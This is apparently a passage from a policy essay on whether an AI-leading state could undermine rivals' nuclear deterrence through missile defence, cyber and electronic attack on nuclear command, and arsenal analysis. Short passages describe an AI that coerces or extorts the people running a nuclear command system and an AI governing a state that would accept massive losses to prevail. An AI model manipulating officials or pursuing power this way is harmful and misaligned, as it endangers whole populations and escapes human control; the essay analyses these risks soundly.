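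The example needs a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, where the two sides break even. The leader might still win at that price, or even at a higher one, if it is much richer. With ten times the laggard's military budget, it could afford to spend $10 for every $1 the laggard spends.

Current estimates are far less favourable to the leader than $10 to $1. The CBO estimates that the first 7,800 interceptors would cost about $170 billion and could engage ten missiles at once, which is $17 billion per missile. The American Physical Society estimates that one more intercontinental missile would cost about $20 million. At those prices, the leader would spend more than $800 for every dollar the laggard spent. Even if the interceptors cost a tenth as much, it would still spend more than $80.

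Slow-burning missiles would be easier to stop. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate that a constellation against Russia's new Sarmat missile would initially cost about $4 billion, or roughly $120 million for each of the 34 silos they consider. Cutting that cost tenfold could make a real difference. But their estimate depends on interceptors costing $1.3 million each, which they think is unlikely, and on intercepting the missile as late as the release of its last warhead, when most of its warheads would already have escaped.

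To estimate how much AI could cut the price of an interceptor, Pimpale examines spending at two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research and development takes 28–48% of their spending and administration 21–22%, and he thinks AI could do much of this work. Production takes the other 31–51%. If research, development and administration cost nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold saving would require production costs to fall by roughly 70–80% as well, and a hundredfold saving by about 97–98%.

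Production also includes white-collar work, and the price of the parts these companies buy includes their suppliers' labour. Pimpale's best example is the star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation. One can cost over $100,000, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. The rest pays largely for research and testing, spread over few sales. But a government ordering 7,800 satellites would spread those costs over many more units even without AI, so the CBO's price may already include some of Pimpale's saving.

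Launch cost is another limit. The American Physical Society assumes that an interceptor and the satellite that carries it weigh about 600 kg together. At Falcon 9's commercial price of about $4,200 per kg, launching the pair would cost $2.5 million. Payload reports that the CBO assumes a price of $500 per kg, but launch would still cost $300,000, three times Pimpale's figure for the whole interceptor. Elon Musk's target of $20 per kg for the much larger Starship would reduce this to $12,000. Lighter interceptors would also cost less to launch, though Stein and colleagues report that one expert considers a proposed 40–80 kg design far too light.

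AI could lower the number of interceptors needed as well as their price. If faster software let the leader fire 15 seconds after a launch instead of 45, each interceptor could reach further. In Stein and colleagues' simple model, the leader would need about 30% fewer interceptors against a Chinese missile that burns for 190 seconds. But the leader would have almost no time to check that the rocket wasn't a peaceful space launch.

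Testing is harder to automate. Fearon argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, and that the same problem applies to a national missile defence. The lagging state could also use decoys it had never shown. Commercial space companies' low-cost methods may make this worse, since the American Physical Society warns that they often reduce reliability.

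Pimpale also assumes that the laggard's costs stay the same. But missiles need engineers and administrators too, so a laggard with good AI could also build them more cheaply. If AI cuts the cost of an interceptor tenfold to $1 million and the cost of a missile fivefold to $200,000, the leader again has to outspend the laggard, by $5 to $1. The gap between the two sides' AI therefore matters more than how good the leader's AI is. China could probably make much of the same saving. Russia and the smaller nuclear powers may have to buy the technology or persuade an ally to share it.

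### How a laggard could answer

The laggard can use up interceptors with decoys instead of complete nuclear missiles. At Pimpale's price of $100,000 per midcourse interceptor, the leader would spend $1 million to hit one warhead and nine indistinguishable decoys, as much as the missile itself cost. Stein and colleagues also mention cheap rockets with no warhead, which would draw fire from interceptors in space. Missiles that burn faster would make those space interceptors less useful. If the Chinese missile burned for 100 seconds instead of 190, the leader would need about four times as many interceptors, even if the leader fired after 15 seconds.

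A lagging state could attack the missile defence's satellites. A 1990 study by an American weapons laboratory, which Stein and colleagues cite, estimated that small ground-launched weapons had a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended interceptors in orbit. Today's anti-satellite weapons probably cost much more than those in the study, and using them could start a war.

Other delivery systems get around some defences. Hypersonic glide vehicles manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere, which makes them hard for midcourse interceptors to hit. Fractional orbital bombardment sends a warhead partway round the Earth in orbit, so it can approach the United States from the south, where American defences are weaker. But both systems need rockets to launch them, and interceptors in space could hit those rockets while their engines were still burning.

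Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, would avoid interceptors in space by crossing the ocean underwater. It would arrive much later than a missile, but a threat of retaliation doesn't depend on speed. However, a leader able to track submarines might track Poseidon too. Cruise missiles and bombers also avoid interceptors in space, but they have to get past air defences.

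No missile shield would stop the warheads that Fearon suggests hiding inside the leader's territory in advance. But as with hidden access to a computer network, revealing them would set off a search, and finding one could start the war its owner hoped to avoid. The lagging state might also lose control of a weapon so far from home. Fearon accepts that AI might become good enough to find such weapons, but he seems to doubt it.

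### Which would be ready first?

The American Physical Society expects a space-based defence to take a decade or more to design and build, and about as long again to expand substantially. AI could shorten the design work. Launching thousands of satellites is no longer unusual, as SpaceX's Starlink network already has more than 10,000. At 600 kg each, the first 7,800 interceptors in the CBO's estimate would need about 270 Falcon 9 launches.

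Some countermeasures would be much quicker. A laggard could add decoys, or put more warheads on missiles designed to carry them, without building a new missile. In 2021 analysts discovered that China was building three missile fields, which turned out to contain about 320 silos. New types of missile take longer to develop. Russia's Sarmat had its second successful test only in May 2026, after several failures. If AI let the leader finish a shield in three years and the laggard needed eight for a new delivery system, the laggard would have to rely on the quicker measures for five years.

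A lagging state would see a space-based missile shield being built, since nobody can launch thousands of satellites in secret. But a leader that had already put interceptors in orbit against North Korea might use better software to greatly improve their aim, or the ability of its other defences to recognise decoys, without any visible change. The American Physical Society notes that a constellation built against North Korea would also threaten China's missiles, and that the United States could readily extend it to cover Russia's.

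A laggard has reason to act early. The leader is decisively protected only once its shield is nearly perfect, but rivals have to start responding years before then. They might even attack the first satellites, while there are too few for the shield to work. That would be the kind of preventive war that Fearon's model describes.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* expects China to keep up with an American missile shield because it has its own AI industry. Russia, whose AI is weaker, would find each new round of the race harder, and Britain, France and North Korea have fewer missiles for a shield to stop. If China led in AI instead, it would start with defences that, according to the American Physical Society, have little strategic value today, and it would have to stop missiles from American submarines in two oceans.

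## Could cyber and electronic attack cut off a rival's nuclear command?

A nuclear missile that survives a first strike can be fired in retaliation only if someone gives the order and it reaches the missile's crew. An AI leader that could neither destroy all of a rival's missiles nor shoot down the rest might therefore try to cut off the crews by attacking the rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors and links that carry warnings and launch orders. The American system has about 250 separate parts by some estimates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and sustaining and modernising it will cost about $154 billion between 2025 and 2034.

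### From warning to launch

In the American system, infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of launch, and radars on the ground then track the missile. Officers compare the two because they work on different physical principles, so a single fault is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. If the attack looks real, the president confers with advisers and decides how to respond. Command posts then send a short coded message to missile silos, bombers and submarines. Each crew checks the codes to confirm that the message came from someone entitled to give the order.

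Cables can carry an order to a silo, but only satellites or radio can reach a bomber in flight or a submarine at sea. The United States relies heavily on satellites for both warnings and orders (Dean, *U.S. Space-Based Nuclear Command and Control*, 2023). It also has E-6B aircraft to relay orders to submarines, using very low radio frequencies that penetrate a short way into seawater.

*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes an "always/never" requirement. Crews must always be able to fire when the president orders it, and must never fire without that order or by accident. The two demands conflict. For example, a commander who waits for better evidence of an attack is less likely to react to a false alarm but has less time to respond to a real one. For regional missile attacks, American doctrine accepts some possible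 false warnings to gain more time to alert forces, according to the Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*.

### What an attack could achieve

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) write in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that an intruder might blind sensors, block genuine orders, send false ones or interfere with the missiles. Even a short delay could matter to a state that plans to launch its silo-based missiles before the attacker's warheads land. A cyberattack could also cause confusion, for instance if satellites indicated a launch but radars showed nothing. Leaders who found an intruder in one network might lose confidence in all the others.

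NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, has received false reports of launches because of faulty computer parts, and once because someone loaded a nuclear war training tape into the live system. Gartzke and Lindsay reason that anything that can happen by accident must be at least technically possible to cause on purpose. But NORAD's staff caught these errors. An attacker would have to cause such an error at a chosen moment, without anyone noticing the preparations or correcting the fault in time.

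Most of the effects would also be temporary. Jamming works only while the jammer is transmitting, and engineers can repair or bypass a damaged network. Canopy Wing was a Cold War American programme known from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained. It reportedly included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to give false orders in computer-simulated voices. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that the United States would have used it without also attacking Soviet nuclear forces. Otherwise, the Soviet Union would soon have restored its links, expected an attack, and fixed many of the weaknesses that the Americans had exploited.

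Cyberattack could still make a disarming strike more likely to succeed. In the earlier example, a leader with a 99% chance of destroying each of 60 launchers had about a 45% chance of missing at least one. If it also had a 90% chance of cutting off all the surviving launchers from command, the chance of retaliation would fall to about 4.5%, just below the 5% that was enough to make the leader keep its promise. But if the laggard could restore contact within a day, the leader would have only that day to find the remaining launchers, and a submarine could stay hidden for weeks while it waited for an order.

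The best-known public case of cyber and electronic attack on a nuclear programme targeted missile tests, not launch orders. In 2017 the New York Times reported that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon in 2014 to step up such attacks on North Korea's missile programme. Many North Korean test launches failed in the following years. The newspaper also reported doubts about the cause, since bad manufacturing and incompetence can destroy missiles too. The US government has never publicly shown that sabotage caused any particular failure. North Korea successfully tested intercontinental missiles later in 2017, so any sabotage at most delayed the programme.

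### How a laggard can keep control, and what it risks

The obvious defence is an air gap, or keeping a network physically separate from the internet and other outside systems. Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, expects that nuclear systems are already air-gapped to a significant degree and says states should make these gaps much more rigorous if AI gets better at hacking. Radio links can't be isolated this way, so he suggests encrypting them and giving senders and receivers printed tables of random codes. Even a perfect imitation of the president's voice would then be useless without the right code.

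An air-gapped system can still be infected when people install software or replace parts. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached equipment that wasn't connected to the internet. Isolation can also make accidents worse, because a crew with fewer outside sources of information has fewer ways to discover that a warning is false. Fearon notes that a state afraid of losing control of its missiles in flight could program them before launch and then cut contact with them. He calls this dangerous, and one reason is that nobody could correct a mistake after launch.

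A state can also send its orders by several routes. If an attacker has a 90% chance of cutting each of five independent links, it has only about a 59% chance of cutting all five. But if all five run the same software, one flaw may be enough to disable them all. Extra links also give operators more equipment to maintain and more places where a fault could produce a false message. Cortino and Murphy say that dispersal and redundancy made the American system more resilient but also more complex.

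Airborne command posts protect against the loss of headquarters on the ground. The American E-4B, a modified Boeing 747, can serve as a command centre for the president, and the E-6B can control the launch of land-based missiles and relay orders to submarines. But every additional command post adds people who could make a terrible mistake. Sending the aircraft up during a crisis may also look to the other side like preparation for an attack.

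Leaders can avoid the need for a last-minute message by delegating authority in advance. *Pre-delegation in Nuclear and Cyber Scenarios* (2017) compares this with the written orders that naval commanders took to sea before long-distance communication existed. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Cutting off their communication with London would therefore not stop them from firing.

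Each commander with authority to launch might use it wrongly. If ten commanders each have a one in 10,000 chance per year of launching by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken launch is about one in 1,000 per year, or 3% over 30 years. A lagging state could reduce this risk by delegating authority only in a crisis, but that is when false alarms are most dangerous and when communications may already have failed.

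Russia's Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, dates from the Soviet period and delegates launch authority semi-automatically. By most public accounts, leaders activate it during a crisis. If its sensors then detect nuclear explosions on Russian territory and it has lost contact with the high command, authority passes to a small crew in a protected bunker. The crew can launch rockets that fly over the country and broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. The United States once had similar rockets, but not the rest of the system. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former American officials, argues that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States doesn't.

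Perimeter makes it much less useful to cut off Russia's leaders, because their silence is one of two conditions for passing authority to retaliate to a bunker crew. But it also creates a risk of mistaken retaliation, because a cyberattack or an ordinary breakdown could meet that condition, and a nuclear accident or a terrorist bomb might meet the other. The crew would then have to recognise the mistake with little information and no way to ask their superiors. A fully automatic system would have no crew to catch it.

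The United States, Britain, France and China have all said that humans will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These pledges rule out letting a machine decide to fire, but not delegating the decision to a junior officer.

### A weapon that can't be shown

A nuclear state loses little by parading its missiles, because the enemy still has no reliable way to stop them. But an AI leader that reveals hidden access to a rival's command system will usually lose that access, as would a laggard that revealed hidden access to the leader's networks. Gartzke and Lindsay note that Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but repairs took only weeks once it was discovered. They conclude that cyber operations are better for winning wars than for deterring them.

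An AI leader that could disable a rival's nuclear command through a cyberattack would face what has been called the cyber commitment problem. It can't offer to reveal its advantage in return for a peaceful settlement, because the rival couldn't credibly promise not to fix the weakness. So the leader keeps quiet, and both sides enter a crisis feeling confident, because the leader believes the rival can't retaliate and the rival believes it can.

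In the earlier example, breaking a promise would gain the leader 10, and retaliation could do 200 in damage. The laggard thinks that the leader sees a 10% chance of retaliation and therefore expects to lose 20 by breaking its word. But the leader has secretly entered the laggard's command network and puts the chance at 1%, so it expects to lose only 2 and breaks the promise. The laggard then makes a nuclear threat, expecting the leader to back down, but the leader ignores it. The threat was empty if the leader is right about its access, but if it is wrong, the two may have a nuclear war that neither thought likely.

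Discovery changes the outcome, though not always for the better. Gartzke and Lindsay set out six possibilities for a crisis in which each side hopes that the other will give way:

| What the target believes | Its command system is sound | An attacker has compromised it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is wrong | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
| There is a breach it can't fix | The attacker can bluff, or the target may fire before it loses the chance | The attacker can coerce it briefly, or the target may fire before it loses the chance |
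| There was a breach and it has fixed it | Suspicion grows on both sides | Suspicion grows on both sides |

A leader that revealed a breach its rival couldn't quickly repair might extract a concession. But Gartzke and Lindsay point out that the rival could back out of the deal once it had repaired the damage, so this leverage would have the same commitment problem as an unenforced promise.

An AI leader's reputation for hacking could weaken a lagging state's nuclear leverage even if the leader never hacked that state's command system. The lagging state's government might see what a superhuman AI could do elsewhere and suspect that it had entered their own system. They could not easily prove otherwise, and might hesitate to make a nuclear threat even if the system were sound. The reputation would do less to help the AI leader carry out a disarming strike, since the missiles would still work.

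Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested how people might behave in such a crisis. They divided 580 players into 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. Some teams received a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time, some learned that the neighbour probably had such a weapon against them, some had both conditions, and some had neither.

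In the more intense of two scenarios, 82% of the teams that had the cyber weapon and no weakness of their own used the weapon, as did 92% of the teams that had both the weapon and a weakness. About 21% of the first group and 11% of the second also used nuclear weapons. No team without the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons. Many teams combined the cyberattack with plans to destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces by other means. Over 30% of the teams that hadn't received the cyber weapon included one in their plans anyway.

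Teams that knew only of their own weakness were generally more cautious about nuclear use, which fits the concern that suspicion alone could restrain a lagging state. But some responded by delegating or automating the decision to launch. One team told lower-level commanders to retaliate for a successful attack on the command system, even if no nuclear weapon had landed. So a cyberattack that the leader expected to prevent a nuclear response might cause one.

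The percentages aren't forecasts of what governments would do. Players ranged from students to senior officials, they had no live opponent, and Schneider and colleagues deliberately gave them a stronger cyber weapon than any state is likely to have. The two states were also equal in every other way, unlike an AI leader and a laggard. Still, the players' confidence is striking because the instructions described the weapon's effects as uncertain. Schneider and colleagues recommend spreading command networks over more nodes and routes, partly because this would make an attacker less sure of success. Such doubt in the leader would itself help a laggard.

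### How much would better AI change?

AI models have become much better at hacking. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, they have successfully attacked simulated company networks.

An AI system's success in breaking into a simulated company network is weak evidence that it could break into an isolated military one. Companies mostly use common software, which the system can study in advance, and they connect their computers so that employees can share information. A tester can also let the system try again after it fails. An attacker of a nuclear command system may face unfamiliar equipment with no outside connection, and one failed attempt could alert the defenders. After getting in, the attacker must stay hidden, perhaps for years, and then cut every important communication route at the right moment. Lindsay (2019) writes that the difficulties of gaining remote access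 to such systems and covertly controlling them "cannot be overstated".

A superhuman AI might overcome some of these difficulties by finding flaws that no human had noticed or by reconstructing a secret network from scraps of intelligence. The modernisation of nuclear command could help it. Cortino and Murphy warn that the United States is moving its nuclear communications towards internet-like networks, which may be unproven under attack. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reports that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are adding AI to nuclear command to process information faster. Officers under pressure may trust a machine's analysis more than their own judgement, so an attacker that corrupted the analysis might not need to cut any communications links.

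Defenders can use AI as well. Scharre and Depp (2026) report that the Pentagon is adding it to the cybersecurity of nuclear command. A laggard's AI would be worse than the leader's, but it would have information about the laggard's own networks and could search them openly, while the intruder would have to hide. Some of the best defences, such as printed codes and separate cables, need no AI.

Hacking could also make an AI leader less sure of itself. Fearon observes that a state whose own networks may contain intruders can't be confident of carrying out any complex operation, and a disarming strike would be among the most complex ever attempted. If both sides worry about this, they may be less willing to attack. He acknowledges that an AI able to find every intruder in its own side's systems while disabling the enemy's systems could greatly strengthen conventional forces, at least for a while,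 but he doesn't know whether that is realistic.

The danger is greatest when the two sides are very unequal. In Gartzke and Lindsay's example, the United States is likely to get into North Korea's systems, and North Korea may not notice. They also worry about the United States and China, though China has a better chance of detecting an intrusion. If China led in AI, it would have to cut off an American command system that has many separate communication routes. That system's reliance on satellites would be one of the more promising weaknesses to attack.

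People may be easier to attack than isolated machines. Fearon considers an AI that could quickly identify, brainwash or extort the people who run a nuclear command system, or even a country's leaders, and admits that he is "not sure what could be done in that case". A laggard could require several officers to agree to each important action, which would force an attacker to corrupt them all, but this offers little protection if the attacker controls the head of government. Restoring a communications link would not help either. Fearon adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the top five problems in such a world. A state that could control another's leaders would have little need to disable their missiles, because it could make them give up the promised share.

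## How few nuclear weapons are enough against a far stronger state?

An AI leader that attacked a lagging state's nuclear forces might destroy most of the missiles, cut off some of the rest and shoot down others. The lagging state would keep its leverage only if the leader still feared the few warheads that might get through. Minimum deterrence is the view that a small survivable arsenal deters even a far stronger state.

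*To Cap the Volcano* (1969), by McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, makes the classic case that a few weapons can be enough. He thought any real political leader would know in advance that losing even one city to one hydrogen bomb would be a catastrophic blunder. In *The Bishops and the Bomb* (The New York Review of Books, June 1983), he called a related idea "existential deterrence". The existence of the weapons deters, whatever the war plans are, because nobody can know what would happen once a nuclear war began.

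But Bundy was writing about superpowers that would each still have many thermonuclear weapons after the other's worst possible attack. He also insisted, as Partisan Review (1983) reported, that a deterrent weapon must meet the test of "survivability". A lagging state with 50 exposed missiles therefore can't rely much on his argument.

Kenneth Waltz applied similar reasoning to small nuclear states in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). He argued that an attacker can't be sure of destroying every weapon, and that the damage from a few warheads on its cities would outweigh anything it could hope to win. China acted for decades as though this were true. According to Jeffrey Lewis's *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* (2007), Chinese leaders believed that deterrence depended little on the size of an arsenal. In the 1990s China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the American mainland.

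French strategists added that the arsenal a state needs depends on what the state is worth to an attacker. General Pierre Gallois, an early advocate of the French bomb, called for deterrence of the strong by the weak. France could never destroy the Soviet Union, but it only had to threaten a loss greater than the value of conquering France. This is the earlier condition, q × C ≥ v, applied to conquest. A small arsenal may therefore protect a small country, because an attacker gains less by conquering it. The argument fails if the leader wants something worth much more than the country itself, such as lasting supremacy over all its rivals.

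### Does superiority matter?

An older school of strategists wanted the United States to plan for using nuclear weapons as well as for threatening to use them. Its members included Albert Wohlstetter, Colin Gray and Herman Kahn, according to Robert Jervis, whom Amadae cites. Matthew Kroenig has made the best-known recent case for a large arsenal. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), he describes a crisis as a contest in which each side raises the risk of nuclear war until one gives way. The side that would suffer less in that war can accept more risk. Kroenig examined 52 pairings of nuclear states in crises and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to prevail.

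His reasoning matters here because a leader might use AI to limit the damage it would suffer. In the earlier example, the leader gained 10 by breaking its promise and stood to lose 200, so it would accept a risk of up to 5%. If better defences cut the loss to 50, it would accept up to 20%.

Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, compares a conventional conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which states bid by accepting risk, so how much each state cares matters at least as much as its conventional strength. The United States has far more warheads than North Korea, but this has not noticeably helped it make North Korea stop building nuclear weapons.

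Both accounts could be right. Nuclear superiority may make the leader willing to accept a greater risk of nuclear war, but still less than a government fighting for survival would accept. Kroenig's evidence is limited, since nuclear states have had few crises with each other and the side with more warheads has often been stronger in other ways.

### Five smaller arsenals

The yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, gives estimates of nuclear forces for January 2026. Kristensen and Korda (2026) stress in *World nuclear forces* that these figures are uncertain, especially for North Korea.

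| State | Warheads | How it would deliver them | Longest range in service |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Britain | 225 | All 120 operational warheads are for submarines | Over 10,000 km |
| France | 290 | 240 for submarines, 50 for aircraft | Over 9,000 km |
| China | 620 | 509 for land-based missiles, 72 for submarines, 20 for aircraft | 13,000 km |
| Pakistan | 170 | 126 for land-based missiles, 36 for aircraft | About 2,100 km |
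| North Korea | 60 | Land-based missiles | Intercontinental, if its warheads work at that range |

After a surprise attack, some of these states could use fewer warheads than their totals suggest. Britain keeps about 40 warheads on the one submarine that is always at sea. If an attacker found and sank that submarine and destroyed the others in port, Britain would have no warheads left to fire. France can also launch nuclear weapons from aircraft, but more than 80% of its warheads are for submarines. The two governments agreed in July 2025 that they could coordinate their nuclear forces. They may align their submarine patrols, in which case an attacker might have to find a British and a French submarine at the same time.

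Britain also gets its missiles from a pool that it shares with the US Navy. This matters little if China leads in AI, but if the United States leads, it could try to withhold missiles or maintenance from Britain if Britain threatened it.

China has far more launchers than Britain or France, but Kristensen and Korda estimate that it keeps only about 34 warheads on its missiles in peacetime. Most of the others are in storage, so an attacker might destroy them without finding the launchers. Pakistan stores all its warheads separately from its missiles. Those missiles can't reach Beijing or the United States, so Pakistan would have to threaten something closer, such as American bases in the Gulf.

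Estimates of North Korea's arsenal vary widely. President Trump said in August 2026 that it had 57 warheads, while South Korea's defence minister put the number at 80 to 120, according to a Reuters report carried by the Carnegie Endowment. A South Korean researcher quoted in Asia News Network's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* estimates 130 to 150. This uncertainty helps North Korea, because an AI leader that destroyed 57 warheads could not be sure that none were left. But Kristensen and Korda know of no public evidence that North Korea has an operational warhead for its intercontinental missiles, so its threat to Seoul or Tokyo is more certain than its threat to Los Angeles.

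### What restrains the United States in Korea?

Fearon uses North Korea to show how much a small arsenal can do. The country has 7% of America's population and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with either of theirs. Fearon argues that before nuclear weapons existed, such a state would have been nearly helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it, but that it can now deter an invasion alone. Kim Jong Un seems to agree. According to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs*, US intelligence says he views nuclear weapons as a "guarantor of regime security".

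But North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the United States had not invaded in the 53 years between the Korean War armistice and that test. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon, and a strong argument against it was that North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul. Fearon himself notes that Seoul is dangerously exposed to conventional missiles. China also fought for North Korea in 1950 and has had a defence treaty with it since 1961. American restraint therefore has at least three possible causes, which are North Korea's nuclear weapons, its conventional threat to Seoul and its alliance with China, and we can't tell from this history how much each one mattered.

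An AI leader would probably find North Korea's artillery easiest to overcome. The guns have to stay within range of Seoul, where drones and precise conventional weapons could target them. If the United States led, the guns would threaten an ally's capital rather than an American city. If China led, guns aimed at Seoul would hardly deter it, and North Korea would have lost its protector. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds that China already has leverage over North Korea through coal and food. But North Korean nuclear missiles can reach Beijing, so nuclear weapons may matter more to North Korea against an AI leader than they have so far.

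### From 50 warheads to two

Wohlstetter argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) that deterrence was no longer simple, as it had been when only the United States could deliver nuclear weapons over long distances. Retaliation now takes several steps, so a warhead's chance of arriving is the product of its chances at each step.

Suppose a laggard has 50 warheads. If 20% survive the attack, 80% of those receive and carry out the order, and 25% of those penetrate the leader's defences, the number expected to arrive is

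50 × 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 2

Each of the 50 warheads has a 4% chance of arriving. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that none arrives is 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%. With 500 warheads and the same odds, 20 should arrive, and the chance that none does is less than one in 700 million. A lagging state with 50 warheads could also double the number expected to arrive by doubling the share that survives, which may be cheaper than building 50 more.

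An attacker that sinks a submarine destroys all the warheads on it, so their failures aren't independent. The same is true of missiles at one base. This dependence doesn't change the average number of warheads that arrive, but it makes it much more likely that none will.

| How 50 warheads succeed or fail | Expected arrivals | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each independently | 2 | 13% |
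| On five submarines, with ten on each | 2 | 44% |
| All on one submarine | 2 | 84% |
| All on one submarine, against defences that stop all or none | 2 | 96% |

In the second and third rows, each submarine has a 20% chance of surviving and an 80% chance of receiving the order, but each of its warheads has a separate chance of getting through the defences. The last row might apply if the leader can tell either all of the warheads from decoys or none of them. There is then a 4% chance that all 50 arrive.

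If harm to the leader rose in proportion to the number of warheads that landed, all four arsenals would threaten it with the same expected loss. But if Bundy was right that losing one city would be a catastrophe, the first warhead to land would do far more harm than the fiftieth. The laggard should then prefer a force that will probably land one or two warheads over one that will probably land none but might land 50.

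Adding more warheads of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. If one new sensor could expose every submarine carrying the 500 warheads, the chance that none would reach its target could still be about 84%.

### How much damage would a leader accept?

In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, judged that deterring the Soviet Union required the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of its people and destroy half its industry. Two warheads would fall far short of that. Bundy thought that analysts who treated tens of millions of deaths as acceptable were living in an unreal world. In *The Logic of Deterrence*, Kenny likewise argues that the superpowers could carry out a deterrent threat with a fraction of their arsenals.

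The only two nuclear attacks in history give some idea of what two small warheads can do. According to *Nuclear Deterrence*, the 15-kiloton bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed about 140,000 people. Hills sheltered part of Nagasaki, so the 21-kiloton bomb dropped there killed fewer, about 74,000. Most North Korean warheads are probably simple fission weapons like these. A British warhead yields 100 kilotons and would flatten about three and a half times as much ground as the Hiroshima bomb did.

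Death tolls leave out other losses. The Cato Institute published an argument that strategists don't adequately evaluate what nuclear war would do to a complex industrial society. Losing a port, a financial centre or a large part of the power grid could do harm far from the explosion. Governments have continued wars after losing millions of people, but usually when they thought defeat would be worse. An AI leader could avoid such losses by sharing its profits, which would be much easier to accept than defeat.

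AI could make the leading state less afraid of retaliation. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that a state can spread its AI infrastructure across many sites and restore destroyed systems from backups. An AI in charge of such a state might accept losing 99% of its side if the enemy lost everything, because the remaining 1% could rebuild without opposition.

The essay's reply is that states which value their civilians are much easier to threaten than an AI with such goals. A democratic United States would not try to overpower China unless it was practically certain to avoid a catastrophic response. This is a good reply as long as the government answers to people who live in the cities. Copying an AI model is also easier than replacing the chips and power stations it needs, and people who are killed cannot be restored from a backup.

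But the author concedes that an authoritarian government may have fewer qualms about sacrifice, and that automation removes a practical reason for protecting civilians once the economy no longer needs their work. The author worries less about a deliberate nuclear war than about leaders who take bigger risks in negotiations. If dispersal halved the loss in the earlier example from 200 to 100, the leader would keep its promise only if it saw at least a 10% chance of retaliation, rather than 5%. Fifty independent warheads would easily meet that threshold. Even 50 on one submarine would meet it, since there would be a 16% chance that at least one arrived. However, the leader might also improve its weapons and defences, which would lower those chances.

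### The incentive to build more

Suppose AI lets the leader reduce the laggard's warhead survival rate to 5%, its rate of successful command to 50% and its penetration rate to 10%. Each warhead then has a 0.25% chance of arriving. If the failures are independent, a laggard with 50 warheads has about a 12% chance of landing at least one, while a laggard with 500 has about a 71% chance. An arsenal that seemed large enough before the leader pulled ahead may therefore seem too small afterwards.

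Smaller nuclear powers are already expanding their arsenals, mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI. President Macron announced in March 2026 that France would increase its arsenal and stop disclosing its size. Britain has raised its ceiling from 225 warheads to 260, and North Korea's Kim Jong Un has promised "exponential" growth. Chung, Han and Karas (2026) say North Korea's expansion could force the United States and South Korea to reconsider whether they can intercept an attack. China's arsenal is growing fastest. But even with more than 1,000 warheads in 2030, China would have only about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States has now, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*.

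States without nuclear weapons may want them more if they can no longer resist an AI leader's conventional forces. Kristensen says in the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) that several such states are talking more about acquiring nuclear weapons or hosting another country's. Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact with Pakistan in September 2025, and Pakistan's defence minister suggested the pact would give the Saudis access to Pakistan's nuclear capabilities, though he also reportedly said nuclear weapons were not "on the radar". If China led in AI, Japan and South Korea might doubt that the United States would still risk its own cities to defend them.

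Bracken observes in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) that nuclear weapons are now deeply embedded even among second- and third-tier powers. As AI makes mobile missiles easier to track, more of these states may fear losing their arsenals in a surprise attack. Fearon adds that advanced AI might make nuclear weapons easier to acquire.

A state building its first bomb, however, provokes its enemies years before it can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. An AI leader would probably be better at finding a secret programme and would have more ways to sabotage it. A state that expects to need nuclear weapons therefore has reason to start before any rival gains such a lead.

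## Can nuclear threats win a share of AI gains, or only prevent attack?

Suppose a lagging state has enough survivable warheads to deter the AI leader from ever invading. The leader then misses its annual payment to that state from AI profits, but it hasn't crossed a border or killed anyone. The lagging state could threaten to destroy one of the leader's cities unless the money arrives, but if it carried out the threat, the leader would probably destroy it in return. To get paid, the lagging state would have to convince the leader that it might start a nuclear war over money.

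### Why compellence is harder

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why compelling a state is usually harder than deterring it. To deter an attack, a state can prepare its forces, announce what it will do if the enemy crosses the border, and wait. To compel, it has to take the initiative and set a deadline. If the deadline passes, the other side hasn't complied, and the state does nothing, everyone learns that it was bluffing.

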